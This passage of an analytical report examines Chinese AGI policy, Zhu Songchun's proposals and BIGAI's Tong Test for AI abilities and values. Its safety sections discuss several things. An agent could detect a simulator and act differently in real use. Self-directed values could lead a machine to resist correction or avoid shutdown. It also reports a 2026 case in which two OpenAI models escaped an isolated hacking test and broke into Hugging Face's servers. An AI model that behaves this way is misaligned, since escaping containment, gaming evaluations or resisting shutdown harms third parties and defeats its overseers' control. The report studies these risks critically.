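In Euclera's English translation of the plan, the government promises "unconventional measures" for decisive breakthroughs in fields such as chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. AGI is not among the named examples. The next section lists AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy as frontiers where the state will strengthen research. A "brain-inspired general intelligence system" is one goal of the brain science programme.

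Zhu would welcome other parts of the plan. The government intends to improve how it selects and funds "non-consensus" projects, those on which experts disagree, and to explore longer funding cycles for basic research. These changes would help with the problems he has described in how China rewards research. But they apply to all the sciences, and many scientists have reasons to want them.

### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

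Five months before the plan, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argued that frontier research and widespread use of AI are two halves of one Chinese strategy. It said analysts were wrong to describe the policy as application-first. In its account, widespread use brings economic returns and political legitimacy, while research gives China control of the underlying technology and a route to AGI.

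The article is right that a state can pursue both. Beijing's support for BIGAI since 2020 and its 2023 measures show public backing for AGI research, and the five-year plan's later mention of AGI is some further evidence. Xi also wanted advances in basic theory in 2025, which suggests he cared about more than deploying existing products.

The claim that AGI is "central" is less well supported. Jamestown treats a 2018 speech by Xi as a key moment but concedes that he did not use the term AGI in it. It traces the goal back to the government's 2017 AI plan, which lists general AI theory among its research topics, but Heide finds that the plan and later documents rarely mention general systems. In its account of August 2025, Jamestown infers an "applied AGI" benchmark from the government's plans for agents and large models.

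The local evidence is similarly ambiguous. Jamestown cites a 2025 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, as an explicit AGI programme. The notice uses the term 通用人工智能 throughout, but its tasks include robot hands, joints and batteries, along with models for scientific research. These may contribute to AGI one day, but a city that only wanted a robotics industry would also fund them.

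The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, by contrast, reads the five-year plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. This reading fits the targets better, because the government has set numbers and dates for adoption but has only committed to exploring AGI. Spending figures would be better evidence of priorities than wording, but Jamestown gives no total for AGI. On the present evidence, AGI is an officially supported research goal, but the government mostly measures the success of its strategy by adoption.

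### Agreement and influence

Zhu asked the government to give AGI the status of Two Bombs, One Satellite, and there is no sign that it did. Parts of his request came about, including national attention to general AI and public support for research. No official reply to his 2023 proposal has been found, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because there are gaps in what ministries publish.

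The timing of the Politburo statement is only weak evidence that Zhu's proposal influenced it. ChatGPT had alarmed both officials and delegates, and Liu and Zhou Hongyi also recommended state support for large models that March. They could all have been reacting to ChatGPT. A reply that cited Zhu's proposal, or a drafter's account of using it, would be much stronger evidence.

If Zhu did shape policy, he more likely did so through his laboratory than through his CPPCC seat. The "new paths" section of Beijing's 2023 measures includes a unified theoretical framework for general AI, and BIGAI describes a unified mathematical framework for AI as Zhu's long-standing aim in its brochure. The city had backed BIGAI for nearly three years by then, so its officials did not need a CPPCC proposal to learn about his ideas. According to the brochure, the city also included Tongtong in its 2024 government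 work report.

Government policy may also have influenced Zhu. As host of the October 2026 People's Daily programme, he promoted the government's AI Plus policy in terms close to those of the delegates who had put applications first. According to People's Daily Online, he said that industrial AI turns workers' experience into reusable abilities for models and frees people for judgment and innovation. He also praised China's commitment to open-source technology, much as Wang had in March. One of the programme's examples was MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that more than 50 countries use through the cloud.

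None of the programme's three examples would qualify as AGI under Zhu's definition. The Chongqing assistant comes closest to meeting his second criterion, because it uses data to look for needs behind residents' requests, but it does so within a service that officials designed. The asphalt factory's model was not given values of its own, but it adjusts production settings, can respond to faults by itself and has cut on-site work by more than a third.

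## Evaluation standards and what the proposals say about AI safety

Zhu has said more about AI safety as the head of a laboratory than as a political adviser. *AI proposals at Two Sessions* focuses on competition in describing his March 2023 proposal and reports no safety measures in it. Zhu wanted "domestically controlled" AGI research, but that means Chinese control of the technology, not human control of AI systems. The same roundup includes other delegates' ideas about risk, such as Kou Gang's call for clear legal limits on generative AI and platforms to monitor its output. Zhu therefore probably gave safety little space, although a reporter may have left a passage out.

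Global Times reported that Zhu, speaking to the press at the March 2024 session, hoped for the "safe development" of AGI. *委员通道丨朱松纯* (2024), a Chinese report by the state broadcaster's CCTV News, ends with the same hope, but gives no method for achieving it and does not mention evaluation standards.

There is no public record of Zhu including evaluation standards in a formal proposal. He promoted his institute's standard, the Tong Test, in the January 2025 interview with Yuan, outside the Two Sessions. According to Yuan's summary, Zhu claimed that the test offers "proactive solutions" to problems of AI safety and governance.

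BIGAI also has a more direct route to regulators through a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and standards, which three institutions run together. According to BIGAI's brochure, the laboratory has given expert advice on several sets of rules, including the interim measures on generative AI and a draft AI law. It also took part in a 2024 cyber-defence exercise of the Ministry of Public Security, where it used a platform that attacks large models to find their weaknesses. The brochure gives no details of the advice, so its effect on the rules is unknown.

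### How the Tong Test works

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Engineering* with Zhu as the last author, argues for a way of testing and describes a platform, but reports no scores. It rejects the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because that test covers only language and depends on the judge. It also argues that ordinary benchmarks are too narrow because people fix the tasks in advance.

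Their alternative places an agent in simulated three-dimensional rooms where objects obey physical laws and the agent can meet other agents, which can include people using virtual-reality equipment.

A task in this world is a change from one kind of situation to another, which the authors write as $T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}})$. Each $\phi$ is a set of states that count as equivalent because they share certain features:

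$$\phi = \{s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\ i = 1, 2, \dots, k\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the simulated world, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, and $t_i$ is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the initial set contains the scenes in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains those in which it is full. The position of the chairs doesn't matter unless the tester makes it one of the features. The platform can generate unlimited tasks by varying the objects, layouts and social situations, though the paper acknowledges that any real test will use a finite sample.

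The test rates an agent's abilities and values separately. It covers five dimensions of ability (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), each with five levels. The team based the levels on milestones in infant development, the judgment of AI experts and the way AI has developed. The test rates values on a single five-level scale, from survival needs through emotional and social values to group values. Each agent receives six numbers, one for each dimension of ability and one for values.

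One example task in the paper is cleaning a table. The platform generates a room with a messy table, and the target is any scene in which the table is tidy. The agent has to recognise the objects, work out where each can stand without falling, and move them there. The paper rates this task at level 2 for vision, level 3 for motor skills, level 3 for cognition and reasoning, and level 2 for values. An agent's level on each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete. If cleaning the table is the hardest task it can do, it gets those four ratings, and its ratings for language and learning come from other tasks. Failure is harder to interpret, because either poor vision or poor motor control could leave the table messy. This is a good reason to test each dimension separately as well, as the paper suggests.

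The platform tests an agent's values without giving it instructions. In one scene, a cup stands too close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves it to a safer place, the testers take this as a sign that it values safety.

Models that lack one of the abilities can still take part, because the platform fills the gap with its own built-in algorithms. This makes comparisons possible, but the rating then partly reflects BIGAI's software. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who considers standard environments like this useful as long as nobody treats them as "definitive measurement devices". His reason is that general intelligence, unlike temperature, has no precise definition.

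### What a rating would tell a regulator

Zhu's claim about safety depends mainly on the value scale, since a very able agent could still be dangerous. The scale measures what an agent does without instructions, which most ability tests leave out. A household robot that ignores a falling cup or a crying baby has a defect that a test of obedience would miss.

But the same action can have several causes. An agent might move the cup to prevent an accident, because it likes tidy tables, or because its training rewarded it for moving cups away from edges. All three would produce the same score but could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. The last is a real possibility because Peng and colleagues also intend to use the test scenes for training. They would regenerate the scenes each time so that an agent could not memorise them, but it could still learn how to behave in simulated rooms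 generally.

An agent that can detect that it is in a simulator is harder to evaluate, because it could behave well there and differently in real use. Changing the simulated furniture would not reveal this, and the article does not discuss the possibility. BIGAI has continued to develop its simulator, and *TongSIM* (2025) describes a version that supports tasks from simple navigation to social simulation with many agents. More realism should narrow the gap between test and use, but a regulator would still need evidence from real deployments to know how much of the gap remained.

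A case from July 2026 shows that examiners also can't assume a capable model will stay within the test environment. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, describes how two OpenAI models were being tested on their hacking ability in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They broke out, inferred that the model-sharing company Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. OpenAI had lowered the models' safety restrictions for the test, so the case is not evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

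Peng and colleagues name no outside examiner, pass mark or consequence of failure. BIGAI designed the test and has used it on its own agent, Tongtong, which is normal for a research tool. To serve as a safety standard, the test would need an examiner with no stake in the result and an authority able to stop the release of a system that failed. There would also need to be a reason to think that a higher value level means a safer machine, because a machine devoted to the good of a group could do a great deal of harm if it were wrong about what that good was.

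### Machines with values of their own

Zhu calls his larger aim 为机器立心, roughly "giving machines a heart" (心 means both heart and mind). In March 2024, he told the press that this was the key to achieving AGI.

The safety argument for it begins with the limits of rules. Peng and colleagues ask whether a household AGI should obey a small child who wants sharp scissors. A machine that only does as it is told will hand them over. Its makers can add a rule about scissors, but they cannot list every dangerous object and situation in advance, and a machine trained on examples may have none that fits. A machine that cares about the child's safety has a reason to refuse even in cases its makers never considered.

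This is a good argument against blind obedience. It is weaker against "data-driven" AI as a whole, because an agent's values also need a source. Peng and colleagues would let an agent learn them from people's preferences, which requires data.

BIGAI's main early experiment on values was more modest than Zhu's aim. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022) studied whether robots could work out what a human partner wanted. The lead author is Luyao Yuan of UCLA, not the journalist who interviewed Zhu. In the study's computer game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map. The scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources, but only the commander knows how much each goal matters to the mission.

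In each round the scouts propose moves, and the commander accepts or rejects them. The scouts then revise their estimate of the commander's priorities, based on how well the reply fits each possible set of priorities and why a helpful commander would choose that reply over another. Considering the commander's reasons lets the scouts learn more from each reply, but it assumes that the commander is trying to teach them.

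The 135 participants were divided equally among three versions of the game. When the scouts gave no reasons for their proposals, their ranking of the goals had a correlation of 0.2 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. At 0.5, the scouts put roughly three-quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order. Explanations did not significantly change how much participants trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes and always reached their destination.

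The study supports the idea that a machine can learn a person's priorities from a few exchanges, at least in a simple game with four goals. It doesn't show that a machine is safer with values of its own. The scouts first treated all the goals as equally important, then adopted the commander's priorities, which the experimenters had assigned. BIGAI's later work has kept this emphasis on the user. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which household robots equipped with large language models consider human preferences as well as physical limits.

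Self-directed values raise a concern that the scout game does not, because a machine that finds its own tasks will keep acting even when people stop giving it orders. If its values are slightly wrong, nobody may notice until it has done something harmful. It may also resist correction, because it would evaluate any proposed change by the values it already has. The Tong Test's value scale adds to this concern because it begins with survival, which the team based on theories of human needs. If that includes the machine's own survival, the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off.

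The Hugging Face case gives some support to both sides. According to Zhong, OpenAI attributed the models' behaviour to an overly narrow focus on their goal. Concern for other people's property might have stopped them, which supports Zhu's position. But Zhong also notes that a system can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined, and he therefore wants clear limits on what agents may decide and do. A machine that also chose its own goals would be even harder to predict.

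At a 2023 safety conference, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how people could control AGI agents. Zhu answered that developers could first confine them in a "cage" and then gradually widen their abilities and values, much as governments first allowed self-driving cars on particular roads. He added that people could better control agents whose cognitive architecture they could represent explicitly and understand. The exchange comes from the March 2025 feature in Science, which BIGAI and Peking University supported.

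Gradual release is sensible because it limits the damage from early mistakes. But someone has to decide when an agent is safe enough for the next stage, which again requires a reliable test. The containment must also work, and OpenAI's did not. Peng and colleagues allow an agent's value system to be explicit, implicit or a mixture. An implicit one, learned from preferences, could be as hard to inspect as the language models that Zhu criticises.

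His team has also described safety in two ways that are difficult to reconcile. In the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu said he would discuss how morality and social norms "emerge" from his framework as a solution to AGI safety. Peng and colleagues, more cautiously, call it essential to build separate systems that regulate and constrain a value-driven AGI, so that it follows the values of society and not those of particular people or organisations. They are right, because a machine whose values have gone wrong cannot reliably judge its own conduct.

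It is also unclear which society's values the machine should follow. In its brochure, BIGAI describes Chinese values and ethics as closer to the ultimate social ethics towards which human civilisation is evolving, but many people outside China, and some inside it, would disagree.

### Zhou Hongyi's proposal

Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 made a formal proposal on AI safety in March 2024. Yu reports that Zhou divided the risks of general AI into three kinds. Technical security covers the model's networks, data and output, content security covers misuse, and "human security" covers the danger that people might not be able to control a very powerful AI. Zhou wanted developers to build security into their models from the start because he thought that adding separate security modules afterwards no longer worked.

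Zhou also wanted the state to draft security standards for large models and to evaluate models against them, according to China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024). The standards would apply to models companies were already building, which is closer to regulation than anything in the public accounts of Zhu's proposal. The reports don't explain how an evaluator would measure controllability, or whether a model that failed would have to stay off the market. Deepfakes and sabotage, the dangers Zhou described in most detail, are easier to test for than controllability.

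Zhou also had a commercial interest. He suggested that the government and state-owned companies work with firms that combine AI and security expertise, and his own company is one of these. The same proposal called large models a contest of national destiny, so he did not see safety as an alternative to competition.

Qi Xiangdong, a CPPCC member who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, has pursued the subject for longer, and made proposals on AI security at the 2025 session, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025). In an interview with China Electronics News during the 2026 session (2026), he called for protection throughout the life of an AI application and warned about robots in particular. Attackers could corrupt a robot's data, exploit its suppliers' software or hijack its signals from nearby. Zhu's household helpers would need this kind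 of security as well, because good values would not protect people from a robot that someone else had taken over.

### China's position in late 2026

By November 2026 the government was planning safety rules much broader than the Tong Test. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the state would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on companies, the government would offer transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision.

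Standards for the whole life cycle could cover what a simulation misses, because incidents after release would count as evidence, but these standards were still only planned. China had no single national law on AI at the time, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted, although it had rules for particular uses. The reports of Wang's announcement name no test or examiner, so they give no sign that the state intends to adopt the Tong Test.

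Two weeks later, Qiushi published a much starker assessment, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that the capabilities of advanced autonomous agents are hard to predict with traditional evaluation methods. Qing also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

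The essay's publication in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, shows that loss of control had become an acceptable subject in official debate, though the essay has no legal force. It also creates a difficulty for Zhu's programme, because Zhu holds that a machine without its own motives isn't yet AGI, whereas Qing treats a machine's goals as a possible source of catastrophe. The two views are compatible if developers can make a machine's goals match what people want and check that they have done so. The essay gives China's leaders a reason to require evidence of that match before they fund more autonomy.

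### The "atomic bomb" and the race

The obvious objection to Zhu's 2023 comparison of AGI to an atomic bomb is that it encourages a race. If the first country to succeed gains a decisive advantage, every month a country spends on safety tests appears to help its rival. Officials in the rival country can then cite the comparison as proof that they must hurry too.

Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that comparing AI to nuclear technology obscures real differences in how the technologies work and cause harm, and encourages people to see a new Cold War in which only two countries matter. They are especially concerned about plans to govern AI on the model of nuclear controls, so their criticism also applies to advocates of safety.

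The comparison also fits poorly with Chinese diplomacy. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, China argued that states should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage and should prevent an arms race. Zhu did not call for absolute military advantage, but in 2023 he cited AGI's military effects as one reason for developing it first.

The best reply is that a country cannot shape the rules if it falls behind. Zhu came close to this argument in January 2025, when he told Yuan that China must use scientific self-reliance to reshape "global discourse power", meaning influence over how the world discusses and governs technology. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, also links leadership in AI to the ability to set standards. Qing similarly argues that developing countries lack computing power and data, so they have little say over the agenda and must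 adapt to other people's standards.

This reply justifies having strong AI laboratories but does not require China to be first. China already had considerable influence by 2026 without building what Zhu calls AGI. Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) records that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

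Some Chinese scientists would use that influence to slow work on superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first. BIGAI's safety laboratory hopes to represent China in international rule-making, where the choice of whether to slow down would arise. If governments agreed to hold back dangerous systems, each would need to trust the others' test results, and none could rely on a score that a laboratory had given its own agent.
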